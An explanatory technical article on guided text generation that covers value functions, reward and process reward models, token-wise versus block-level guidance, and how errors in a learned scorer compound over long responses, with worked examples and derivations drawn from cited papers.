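# How errors in a learned scorer compound during guided text generation, and why guiding blocks can beat guiding every token

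## How a scorer steers a language model as it writes

Guided text generation methods control what a language model writes, as it writes, without retraining it. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler draws one and adds it to the text. Guidance adds a second model to score the text and uses the scores to change which tokens or passages are kept.

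People use guidance to keep a translation formal, make a chatbot less likely to say something harmful, or push a model towards correct solutions in mathematics. The guide can be much smaller than the model it steers. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (*Q♯*, 2025) used a one-billion-parameter guide to raise a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 60.6% to 63.1% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a guided 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model is comparable in accuracy to the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets.

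The base model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the unmodified language model. Given a prompt $x$, it writes a response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_H)$, where the number of tokens $H$ is called the horizon. A prefix is the prompt together with the part of the response written so far, and $y_{1:h}$ is the first $h$ tokens of the response. A learned scorer is any trained model that rates finished or unfinished text. Scorers include reward models, which rate finished responses; process reward models, which judge whether each step of a solution is correct; and value functions, which predict how a prefix will turn out. "Verifier" is a looser word for a scorer, often one with a yes-or-no output.

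### The distribution to aim for

Suppose that every finished response has a true final score $\tau(x,y)$, which is never negative. The target distribution reweights the base model by that score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\tau(x,y).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to": after the multiplication, one rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

In the simplest case, $\tau$ is 1 for a response that passes some test and 0 for one that fails. Then $\pi^*$ is the base model's distribution with the failing responses removed and the passing ones kept in their original proportions. When quality is a matter of degree, the usual choice is $\tau = \exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly reward counts. At $\beta = 0.5$, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative weight by $e^2$, or about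 7.4.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) treats guidance as a sampling problem rather than a search for the single highest-scoring response. One reason is that many applications need to preserve the base model's variety and general abilities. Another is some empirical evidence that sampling is more robust to an imperfect scorer.

### The value function, and why it is enough

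The target distribution concerns whole responses, but the base model writes one token at a time. To sample from $\pi^*$ in the same way, a sampler needs the next-token probabilities of $\pi^*$, and those depend on how each prefix is likely to end. The true value function holds exactly that information:

$$V^*(x, y_{1:h}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\tau(x, y_{1:H}) \mid y_{1:h}\big].$$

The value of a prefix is the average final score when the base model completes it without guidance. If the score is pass or fail, the value is the probability that the completed text passes.

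To get from here to the next-token probabilities, take a prefix and add up $\pi^*$ over all the ways of finishing it. Each term in the sum is a base-model probability times a final score, so the total is the base-model probability of the prefix times the average score of its completions:

$$\pi^*(y_{1:h} \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:h} \mid x)\,\frac{V^*(x, y_{1:h})}{V^*(x)},$$

where $V^*(x)$ is the value of the bare prompt. Dividing by the same expression for the prefix one token shorter gives

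$$\pi^*(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{V^*(x, y_{1:h})}{V^*(x, y_{1:h-1})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so it only rescales the probabilities. At each step, the sampler multiplies each next-token probability by the value of the prefix that token would create, rescales, and draws a token. Repeating this until the text is complete gives an exact sample from $\pi^*$. Multiplying the formula over all $H$ positions shows why, because the intermediate values cancel in pairs and leave only the factor $\tau(x,y)/V^*(x)$.

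*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) derives the pass-or-fail version from Bayes' rule. The probability of a token, given that the finished text will have the wanted attribute, is proportional to the token's ordinary probability times the probability that the text will have the attribute given that token.

Suppose the base model begins its response with A or B, each with probability 0.5, and then succeeds with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. The guided weights are $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ for A and $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$ for B, so after rescaling, the guided model picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. It weights later tokens the same way, and it never picks a token that makes failure certain, because that token has value zero. Every guided response therefore succeeds, and one in five still starts with B, the same fraction as among the base model's successes.

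Here the scorer has to report the chance of success, not just whether success is still possible. Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) prove this in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, using a base model that writes random binary strings and a rule that forbids only the string of all ones. At length two, the permitted strings are 00, 01 and 10, and each should appear a third of the time. A perfect yes-or-no verifier accepts either first token, since both can lead to a permitted string. But only a 0 can follow a 1, so 10 appears half the time and the other two strings a quarter of the time each. The true chance of success is 1 after a first token of 0 and 0.5 after a 1, and weighting the first token by these values gives each string its correct probability of one third.

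### KL divergence, and which average to use

The standard measure of how far guidance has moved the output from the base model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a guided distribution $\pi$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

the average, over guided responses, of the log of how much likelier guidance has made them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

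In the A-or-B case, moving the first token from 50/50 to 80/20 adds 0.19 nats of divergence from the base model. Avoiding failure in the rest of the response adds another 0.50 on average. The total is 0.69, or $\log 2$, because the guided distribution keeps exactly the successful half of the base model's output. The divergence over a whole response is always the sum of the expected divergences at each token.

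Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a small divergence from the base model is desirable because it implies that the model's abilities largely survive. The same concern gives the target its exponential form. The target distribution $\pi^*$, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, maximises expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model. Any other distribution $\pi$ falls short of that maximum by exactly $\beta \cdot \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, so KL divergence also measures how badly a sampler misses its target.

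With graded rewards, the exact guide is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over completions. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) instead weights tokens by the exponential of the average reward, and the two can disagree sharply. Zhou and colleagues give a case where a safe branch always earns 0.1 and the other branch earns 1 with chance 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Suppose the base model picks the branches equally often and $\beta = 0.1$. The average rewards are 0.1 and 0.05, so the exponential-of-average rule takes the safe branch 62% of the time. Under the exact target, the rare full reward has a weight of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the safe branch is taken about 0.25% of the time.

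Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule, Controlled Decoding, is optimal for an objective that balances reward against divergence one token at a time, which they acknowledge is more restrictive than the whole-response version. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments with Llama 3 8B on MATH, Controlled Decoding scored 24.9% at a divergence of 15.3 nats, while guidance by the exact formula scored 27.1% at 7.1 nats. The unguided model scored 25.4%. The two methods also trained their guides differently, so the formula may not account for the whole gap. Mudgal and colleagues limit their comparisons to divergences under 10 nats, beyond which guided models show significant signs of overfitting to the reward.

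### Four procedures

Token-wise guidance is the direct application of the formula, with a learned value function $\hat V$ in place of $V^*$:

1. The base model assigns a probability to each candidate next token.
2. The scorer rates the prefix that each candidate would produce.
3. The sampler multiplies the two numbers, rescales, draws a token, and returns to step 1.

In FUDGE (Future Discriminators for Generation), the scorer is a lightweight classifier. Yang and Klein train it on prefixes labelled by how the complete text turned out, and for speed they score only the base model's 200 most likely next tokens. The token-wise form of Controlled Decoding multiplies each candidate token's probability by $\exp(\lambda \hat V)$, which amounts to adding $\lambda \hat V$ to its log-probability. A larger $\lambda$ steers the output more strongly, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the base model's output.

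Block-level guidance applies the scorer once every $M$ tokens instead of at every token. The base model samples $K$ continuations of $M$ tokens each from the current prefix. The scorer rates the $K$ extended prefixes, then one continuation is added to the text and the rest are discarded. Mudgal and colleagues keep the continuation with the highest score and call the method blockwise best-of-$K$.

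Best-of-$K$ samples $K$ complete responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It scores only finished text, so an ordinary reward model is enough. Its divergence from the base model is at most $\log K - (K-1)/K$. Beirami and colleagues show that this expression is only an upper bound, though many papers have used it as the exact divergence. In their example, which has two equally likely outcomes, one good and one bad, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, while the formula grows without limit as $K$ increases.

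In the notation of *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), step-level beam search keeps up to $b$ prefixes, where $b$ is the beam width, and samples $N$ continuations of each. It scores the candidates, keeps the best $b$ and repeats. In work on mathematical reasoning, a continuation is usually one step of the solution, and the score comes from a process reward model, as in *Know What You Don't Know* (2025). *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) also studies lookahead search, a variant that uses more compute. It writes a few steps past each candidate and judges the candidate by the score at the end of that rollout. With a beam width of one, step-level beam search is blockwise best-of-$K$ with solution steps as the blocks.

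These procedures differ in how often the sampler uses the scorer and in what it does with the scores. It can reweight the candidates and draw among them, or keep only the top candidate. The two choices are independent, though discussions often conflate them, and every combination is a usable method.

| When the scorer is consulted | Reweight and draw | Keep only the top |
|---|---|---|
| After every token | Token-wise guidance | Greedy token selection |
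| After every block of $M$ tokens | Block-level rejection sampling | Blockwise best-of-$K$ |
| Once, at the end | Whole-response rejection sampling | Best-of-$K$ |

Rejection sampling draws a candidate from the base model, accepts it with probability proportional to its score, and draws again if it is rejected. This reweights the candidates without listing them all. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes token-level methods that fit the greedy case in the table, selecting each next token by an objective that combines the base model with a reward.

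Keeping the highest-value block does not sample from $\pi^*$, even with a perfect value function. In the A-or-B case, with the first token as a block, a sampler that keeps the highest-value of $K$ candidates ends up with B only when all $K$ draws are B. The probability of A is therefore 0.75 for $K = 2$ and 0.94 for $K = 4$, and it approaches 1 as $K$ grows, while the target is 0.8. Best-of-$K$ applies the same rule to finished responses, where a success that began with B scores as high as one that began with A. If ties are broken at random, its share of A approaches 0.8 as $K$ grows.

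### Why guide unfinished text at all

Whole-response rejection sampling also samples from $\pi^*$ and needs only the final score, but it can take many tries. With a pass-or-fail score, the expected number of tries is one divided by the base model's chance of passing. If that chance is one in ten, it takes ten tries on average, and there is little reason to build a more complex method. But the chance often shrinks as responses get longer. A response that needs 100 steps, each right with probability 0.9, is entirely right about once in 38,000 tries.

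Botta and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which the base model writes $D$ binary tokens by fair coin flips and only the all-zeros string passes. Sampling whole strings until one passes takes $2^D$ tries on average, each $D$ tokens long. With a perfect verifier for prefixes, the sampler can redraw each token until it gets a zero, which takes an average of two draws per position, or $2D$ in total. For $D = 20$, that averages about 21 million calls to the base model without the verifier and 40 with it.

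In general, no algorithm can avoid this without some information about prefixes. In another of their constructions, the first $D-1$ tokens are again coin flips, and the last token always makes the string fail unless the earlier ones match one secret sequence. Querying any other sequence only rules out that sequence, so any algorithm needs at least $2^{D-1}$ expected queries in the worst case. They also show that generation can be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, even when the base model is simple and checking a finished answer is easy.

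Rohatgi and colleagues generalize this comparison. The computation needed for whole-response rejection sampling grows with the largest ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over complete responses. With a perfect value function, the computation needed for token-wise guidance grows with $H$ times the largest such ratio for a single next token, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the all-zeros example, the largest ratio is $2^D$ for complete responses and 2 for a single token.

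A less artificial case comes from Yang and Klein, who gave the language model GPT2-Medium the first line of the closing couplet from each of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets and had it write the second. The new line had to scan as iambic pentameter, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. The unguided model never succeeded, and the 10 million samples of its text used as training data contained essentially no correct couplets, so sampling until one passed would have been hopeless. But the samples did contain many separate examples of metre, rhyme and sentence endings. Three small predictors, one for each requirement, steered the same model to success on 44% of the lines, compared with 21% for a version fine-tuned on similar data. The steered text was somewhat less fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another language model, rose from 44 to 71.

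Guiding prefixes also lets readers see text sooner. Best-of-$K$ has to finish all $K$ responses before showing any of them, while a block-level method can release text every $M$ tokens.

All of these savings depend on a good enough substitute for $V^*$. Computing $V^*$ requires averaging over every way the base model might finish a prefix, which is typically intractable, so practitioners fit $\hat V$ to a sample of completions and accept some error.

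## Where learned scorers go wrong on unfinished text

The most direct way to fit a value function is regression on sampled completions, which Rohatgi and colleagues use in their experiments. The developer draws a set of prompts, has the base model answer each one, and records the final score of every answer. A network then learns to predict that score from the first $h$ tokens by minimising the squared error:

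$$\hat V = \arg\min_{V} \sum_i \Big(V(x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}_{1:h}) - \tau(x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}_{1:H})\Big)^2.$$

Predicting the average outcome minimises squared error, so $\hat V$ would equal $V^*$ with unlimited data, a flexible enough network and perfect training, but real training meets none of these conditions.

Learned scorers go wrong partly because their training labels are noisy. Each label is a single outcome, but the scorer has to learn the average outcome over possible completions. A developer can complete the same prefix several times and use the average as the label, but every completion requires another run of the base model. Sun, Li and colleagues, in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction*, trace errors in the training labels to the small number of completions that developers have the compute to run. If a prefix leads to a correct answer 5% of the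 time and a developer completes it eight times, all eight completions fail about two times in three, which gives a label of 0. Otherwise the label is at least 0.125, or two and a half times the true value. The scorer can average out the noise over many similar prefixes, but only if it treats them as similar.

The final score can also fail to measure what people want. *OPV* (2025), a paper on checking mathematical reasoning, describes a model that guesses the correct answer but fails to prove it. If $\tau$ checks only the answer, flawed reasoning that often ends in a correct guess has a high true value, and more training data will not lower it.

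Mudgal and colleagues also use a second training loss, CD-Q, which replaces most of the sampled outcomes with the scorer's own predictions. It relies on an identity known as the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(x, y_{1:h}) = \sum_{z} \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y_{1:h})\, V^*(x, y_{1:h}, z).$$

The value of a prefix is the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CD-Q puts $\hat V$ on both sides of this equation and penalises the squared difference, using the actual reward only where the text is complete. Averaging over every possible next token, instead of using only the one sampled, removes much of the noise. But information about outcomes reaches early prefixes only through a chain of predictions, so a mistake about late prefixes becomes a wrong label for earlier ones.

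### Reward models applied to prefixes

Many scorers learn from comparisons instead. A judge sees two complete responses to a prompt and picks the better one, $y^w$, over the other, $y^l$. The reward model $r$ then learns to make these choices probable under the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(y^w \text{ preferred to } y^l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^w) - r(x,y^l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A reward model of this kind suits best-of-$K$, but some guidance methods apply it to prefixes, among them ARGS, a token-wise method from 2024. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Supervised Value Models for Enhancing Mathematical Problem-Solving Capabilities of Large Language Models*, observe that search methods for mathematics likewise rely on verifiers originally designed for best-of-$K$.

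Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that training a reward model on comparisons of complete responses does not constrain its scores for prefixes. A response's score can be split into contributions from each token, and the comparisons constrain only the total. In their extreme example, the last token contributes the whole reward and every earlier token contributes zero. This reward model fits the comparisons perfectly, but a sampler guided by it behaves exactly like the base model until the final token.

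The theorem is about what the training allows, but an actual network processes a prefix with the same weights as a full response, so its scores for prefixes may still carry some information. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, measured how much. They call a scorer "score consistent" if, whenever it rates one response at least as high as another, it also rates every prefix of the first at least as high as the equally long prefix of the second. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies, they cut both replies in each pair to the same length and checked whether the reward model still preferred the one from the better reply. It did so for only 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens, where guessing would give 50%.

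These figures overstate the scorers' errors, because even a perfect value function would score below 100%. In the earlier A-or-B case, the base model succeeds with probability 0.8 after A and 0.2 after B. If we pair a random success with a random failure and compare their first tokens, the success has the higher-valued token in 64% of pairs, the two tokens are the same in 32%, and the failure has the higher-valued token in 4%. A perfect value function would therefore score 64% on this test. Nobody knows the corresponding ceiling for HH-RLHF.

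Xie and colleagues also had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 stand in for human judges and compare the prefixes themselves. The reward models agreed with these judges on more than 65% of pairs at every prefix length. But at 5 tokens, the judges favoured the prefix of the better reply less than 45% of the time. Reward models therefore seem to mostly rate the words they are given, much as a person would, rather than forecast how the reply will turn out.

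An obvious fix is to train the scorer on prefixes too. Rashid and colleagues cut each pair of responses to every possible length and treat the prefix of the preferred response as preferred. A year later, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gave a counterexample to this method. Suppose the data contain three comparisons: an excellent response beats a mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats two bad ones. The excellent response and both bad ones share the same opening. That opening wins only one of its three comparisons, so training scores it below the mediocre response's opening, even though it is the only way to reach the excellent response. A prefix's score therefore depends on which continuations happen to be in the dataset and how often each appears.

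Xie and colleagues also train on shortened pairs, but they discard a pair when a whole-response reward model ranks it in the opposite order to its label, and they give more weight to pairs whose scores from this model are further apart. They report that their scorer improves existing guided-search methods by 3.6% to 10.3% in GPT-4's ratings, across dialogue, summarisation and reasoning. This is evidence that the mismatch hurts guided search, though the filter relies on the same kind of reward model whose prefix scores are in doubt.

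Rashid and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to regression on completions. In their example, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so a scorer trained on average reward ranks the second prefix higher, even though the best response begins with the first. They propose giving each prefix the value of its best possible completion, because they argue that a scorer meant to improve the base model should not depend on that model.

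This is a defect if the goal is to find the single highest-scoring response, but sampling from $\pi^*$ requires a value function that depends on the base model. The exact guide averages $\exp(r/\beta)$. At $\beta = 1$, its value is about 202 for the risky opening and about 55 for the safe one, so the risky one ranks higher after all. At $\beta = 10$, the values are 1.19 and 1.49, and the safe one correctly ranks higher.

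### Labels for single steps

Process reward models often learn from judgements of individual steps. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), people labelled the steps of model-written solutions to MATH problems, and supervision stopped at the first incorrect step. A solution's score was the probability that every step was correct, computed as the product of the steps' individual probabilities of being correct.

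Such a score estimates whether the steps so far are correct, whereas the value function estimates how the finished solution will turn out. Every step so far can be correct in an approach that won't reach the answer, and a solution with a mistake in it can still recover. Multiplying the step scores also penalises length. Five steps that each have a 98% chance of being correct score 0.90, and twenty score 0.67. Because the labels stop at the first mistake, training does not directly constrain the scores of the steps after it.

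### The parity task

Even with clean labels of the right kind, some prefixes are harder to score than others. For example, a half-finished sentence is often harder to score than a complete one. Rohatgi and colleagues built a small artificial task to isolate this effect.

The text is a string of 0s and 1s, divided into $M$ segments of $K$ tokens each. The base model chooses the first $K-1$ tokens of each segment by fair coin flips. It then sets the last token to their parity, which is 0 if they contain an even number of 1s and 1 if they contain an odd number. A response passes if every segment ends in 0.

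With $K = 4$, suppose a segment begins 1, 0. If the third token is 1, the count of 1s is even, so the fourth token has to be 0 and the segment passes. If the third token is 0, the count is odd, so the fourth has to be 1 and the whole response fails. Since the third token determines whether the segment passes, the true value of the prefix doubles if that token is 1 and falls to zero if it is 0.

To judge a prefix that stops one token before the end of a segment, a network has to compute the parity of $K-1$ tokens. Parity is known to be hard to learn by gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, because any smaller set of those tokens carries no information about the answer, so training has no partial pattern to build on. Once the segment has ended, the network only has to check that each completed segment ends in 0, which is easy to learn.

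Rohatgi and colleagues therefore expect a long stretch of training in which the scorer is nearly exact everywhere except one token before each segment's end, where it gives both options half the value of the right one. Token-wise guidance then picks the right token there with probability 1/2. The scorer can detect a failure at the next position, but the base model allows only one token there, so the sampler has no alternative. It gets through eight segments with probability $(1/2)^8$, or 1 in 256.

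The unguided base model also passes 1 time in 256, so a scorer that is exact at four positions out of five (with $K=5$) does not raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the problem. With eight segments, this idealised scorer's mean squared error against the true value, over text from the base model, is below 0.002 at every position. The error is small because the values are tiny early on, and by the time they are large, most of the base model's strings have already failed.

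To see whether trained networks behave this way, they fitted a separate small network for each prefix length, using strings of 8 to 10 segments with 4 or 5 tokens each. For eight segments of five tokens, they also measured the error by position. At each length, they took 100 correct prefixes from the target distribution and computed the probability that token-wise guidance would choose a wrong next token, which is always zero with the true value function. As predicted, training was substantially more efficient at the ends of segments than one token earlier. However, as defined, this measure cannot register an error at the end of a segment, because the base model allows only one next token there. The informative result is therefore how long into training the errors last at the position before. While the networks had learned the ends but not the positions before them, a sampler that could go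 back and erase tokens found passing strings faster than token-wise guidance did.

### Three measures of accuracy that can mislead

Guidance leads the sampler to text that the base model seldom writes, so a scorer's average error on unseen text from the base model can be a misleading test, though it is a natural one. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which a scorer passes a reasonable-looking test but is useless for guidance. Each case uses binary tokens, and the numerical examples use sequences of 40 tokens.

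A learned scorer can have a small average error on the base model's text and still guide generation badly. Suppose the base model writes 40 tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A response scores 0 unless its first 20 tokens are all 0. About a million responses meet that condition, and each scores roughly one millionth, except that one response with a secret second half scores 1 more. That response scores as much as all the others together, so guided generation should produce it about half the time. The learned scorer in this example is exact for the first 20 tokens, then gives every longer prefix that starts with those 20 zeros the same tiny score. Averaged over the base model's text, the ratio of true to learned score is within one part in a million of 1, because the base model almost never writes the prefixes where the scorer is wrong. But the scorer has no information about the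 secret, so any sampler that relies on it alone will produce some secrets at most once in a million tries. A sampler that can also check the true score still has to search about a million candidates.

A scorer has **small additive error** when its learned value is close to the true value for every prefix, including rare ones. In this example, the base model again flips coins, and only one secret string of 40 tokens passes. The scorer gives 0 to every prefix of up to 20 tokens and is exact after that. The true value of a correct 20-token prefix is about one in a million, so the scorer is never off by more than that. But a sampler has to guess the first 20 tokens without guidance, which takes about a million attempts. On a hard problem, the true values of early prefixes are so small that even a tiny additive error can be as large as the values themselves. Additive error also depends on an arbitrary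 choice of units, since halving all learned and true values halves the error without changing the sampling problem.

Adding a small constant to every learned value partly repairs this. If the error is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $V^*(x)$, the base model's average score on the prompt, then adding $\varepsilon V^*(x)$ makes the scorer meet a condition that supports good sampling. The added amount stops the scorer from ruling out a prefix only because its estimate was near zero. However, the developer needs to know $V^*(x)$, and it is an open question whether this requirement can be avoided.

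**Small mean squared error in the log of the value** is a natural goal for graded rewards, because $\beta \log V^*$ has the same units as the reward. The log also makes errors on small values visible. In this construction, the base model almost always starts with 1, while the target distribution starts with 0 half the time and then follows a secret string, departing from it only rarely. The scorer is exact after a 1. After a 0, it gives every prefix the value that prefix would have if it matched the secret string.

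The misjudged prefixes are rare under both distributions, because text from the base model seldom starts with 0 and text from the target seldom departs from the secret string. With rewards between 0 and 1, the scorer's mean squared error is below 1 in 64,000 on text from either distribution. Yet the target gives the secret response a probability of at least a quarter, and for some secrets, any sampler that cannot check the true reward gives it a probability over 100 billion times smaller. A low squared error on text from the target distribution is therefore not enough to show that a scorer will guide a sampler well. The sampler cannot avoid the misjudged prefixes, because the scorer rates them as highly as the correct one.

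### The ratio of learned to true value

All of these constructions fail a stricter test, which bounds the multiplicative error:

$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{V^*(x, y_{1:h})} \;\le\; 1 + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every prefix.}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a prefix whose true value is 0.001 must score between about 0.0009 and 0.0011. The scorer cannot round it down to zero or give a near-hopeless prefix the same score as a promising one. The bound limits the ratio of the score to the true value, so it does not depend on units. Under this bound, and with the true score available for finished text, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a sampler that can erase tokens can get arbitrarily close to the target distribution in time polynomial in the horizon. They prove a weaker guarantee when the ratio and its inverse each average at most slightly above 1 over text from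 the target distribution. The bound does not give token-wise guidance the same guarantee, because small errors in the ratio can build up from one token to the next.

Standard training does not ensure such a bound. Regression theory usually gives additive or squared-error guarantees, averaged over the training text, and Rohatgi and colleagues leave open the question of when ordinary methods do better. The parity scorer violates the bound outright, since it gives a positive score to prefixes whose true value is zero. Erasing tokens still helped in that case, which suggests that the bound is sufficient but not necessary.

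Checking the ratio also takes many samples. Estimating a value of 0.5 to within about 10% takes around 100 completions of the same prefix, and estimating a value of 0.01 to the same relative precision takes about 9,900. The low values on hard problems are the ones the other measures fail to test.

High held-out accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a scorer will guide well. If a test set mixes prefixes from many prompts, a scorer can do well on it by telling easy problems from hard ones and attempts that can still succeed from those that can't. Token-wise guidance uses neither ability, because it only compares continuations of the same prefix. A scorer that doubled every correct value would still guide perfectly, since a factor shared by all the continuations cancels when the sampler rescales the probabilities. A more relevant test takes prefixes from guided text and checks, at each position,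 whether the scorer gives the candidate next tokens the right relative values. On the parity task, the idealised scorer would do no better than chance on this test at every position where the choice matters.

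## How small errors compound when every token is guided

Token-wise guidance uses the learned scorer at every position, so a sampler that writes 200 tokens makes 200 choices based on slightly wrong scores.

### The product identity

Let $\rho$ be the ratio of learned to true value:

$$\rho(y_{1:h}) = \frac{\hat V(x, y_{1:h})}{V^*(x, y_{1:h})}.$$

A ratio of 1.05 means that the scorer overrates the prefix by 5%. Token-wise guidance picks the next token with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\hat V$, which is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}V^*\rho$. Since $\pi_{\text{ref}}V^*$ is proportional to the target's next-token probability, rescaling gives

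$$\hat\pi(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1}) = \pi^*(y_h \mid x, y_{1:h-1})\,\frac{\rho(y_{1:h})}{\bar\rho(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the distribution that the guided sampler produces, and $\bar\rho(y_{1:h-1})$ is the average of $\rho$ over next tokens drawn from the target distribution. Dividing by this average removes any error that all the candidates share, so a token becomes too likely only if the scorer overrates it by more than the average.

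Multiplying over all positions gives the probability of a whole response:

$$\hat\pi(y \mid x) = \pi^*(y \mid x)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\rho(y_{1:h})}{\bar\rho(y_{1:h-1})}.$$

If every ratio lies between $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $1+\varepsilon$, each factor in the product lies between $1/(1+\varepsilon)^2$ and $(1+\varepsilon)^2$. The error over a whole response can therefore reach $(1+\varepsilon)^{2H}$, which grows exponentially with the horizon $H$. With $H = 200$, a scorer that is never wrong by more than 5% ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) could make some response $1.05^{400}$, or about 300 million, times too likely.

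Only very rare responses can come near this limit. The factor at one position is largest only when the scorer overrates the chosen token as much as the bound allows and underrates nearly everything else the target might pick. The target then seldom picks the chosen token, and a response needs 200 such tokens in a row. The worst-case factor is therefore a poor guide to typical output.

### A scorer that slightly prefers one letter

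Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which the typical effect is easy to calculate. The base model writes $H$ letters, each equally likely to be a, b or c, and a response passes if it contains no c. Under the target distribution, every string of $H$ a's and b's is equally likely. The true value of an $h$-letter prefix without a c is $(2/3)^{H-h}$, the chance that none of the remaining letters is a c.

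The learned scorer is exact except that it overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the guided weights for *a*, *b* and *c* are proportional to 1.1, 1 and 0. The sampler therefore picks *a* with probability $1.1/2.1$, or about 0.524, instead of the target's 0.5.

Total variation distance measures the effect on the whole distribution. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of responses, and ranges from 0 if the distributions are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. In this task, the guided probability of a string depends only on how many a's it has, so comparing the distributions of the number of a's is enough.

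| Letters in the response | Average number of a's, target | Average number of a's, guided | Standard deviation | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 524 | 16 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

At 100 letters, the surplus of a's is about half a standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation. At 10,000 letters, it is nearly five standard deviations, so you can tell from almost any single response which sampler produced it.

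The surplus is about $\varepsilon H/4$ letters, while the standard deviation is $\sqrt{H}/2$. Their ratio is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}/2$, so the total variation distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt H$ until it approaches 1. Halving the scorer's error allows responses four times as long for the same distortion.

Individual strings can be much further from their correct probabilities. Under the target, at least half of all responses have no more a's than b's. When responses are 10,000 letters long, the guided sampler produces each of those strings at most 1/85,000 as often as it should.

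Even so, every string the sampler generates passes. This is true of any pass-or-fail task where the ratio bound holds for every prefix and for the finished text, because the scorer then assigns zero to every prefix that cannot succeed, and the sampler never picks one. Compounding changes how often each passing response appears, which matters to someone who wants varied answers but not to someone who needs just one. The parity task had worse results because its scorer violated the bound.

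The errors can favour different letters after different prefixes and still compound just as much. Suppose we flip a coin for each prefix to decide whether the scorer overrates a or b as the next letter. The number of overrated letters in a response then follows the same distribution as the number of a's did before, so the total variation distance at each length is unchanged. But in long responses, a's and b's now appear about equally often, so checking letter frequencies would not reveal the errors.

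### How far the square-root law extends

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the total variation distance is at most $H\sqrt{2\log(1+\varepsilon)}$ for any scorer that satisfies the ratio bound. This guarantee is very loose. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $H = 100$, the limit is about 44, but total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

Two standard inequalities give a tighter limit. At each position, guidance multiplies the target's probabilities by ratios whose logarithms span a range of at most $2\log(1+\varepsilon)$. Hoeffding's lemma, which concerns quantities with a limited range, then implies that each token adds at most $(\log(1+\varepsilon))^2/2$ nats to the KL divergence from the target. These contributions add up over the response. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to the square root of half the KL divergence, so

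$$D_{\text{TV}}(\hat\pi, \pi^*) \le \frac{\sqrt{H}}{2}\,\log(1+\varepsilon).$$

The error in the letter task is therefore within a constant factor of the largest possible error in the distribution as a whole. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $H = 200$, the scorer can misplace at most 35% of the total probability, even though it could make a single rare response almost 300 million times too likely.

This disagrees with Rohatgi and colleagues, who say that, with graded rewards, a loss proportional to the error times $H$ is inherent to token-wise guidance. Their calculation counts only the overrated token's contribution to the KL divergence. If three tokens are equally likely under the target and the scorer overrates one by 10%, that token contributes 0.022 nats, but the other two together contribute −0.021, so the total is about 0.001. For small errors, the loss per token is therefore proportional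 to $\varepsilon^2$, and a linear rate is possible only when the errors are large.

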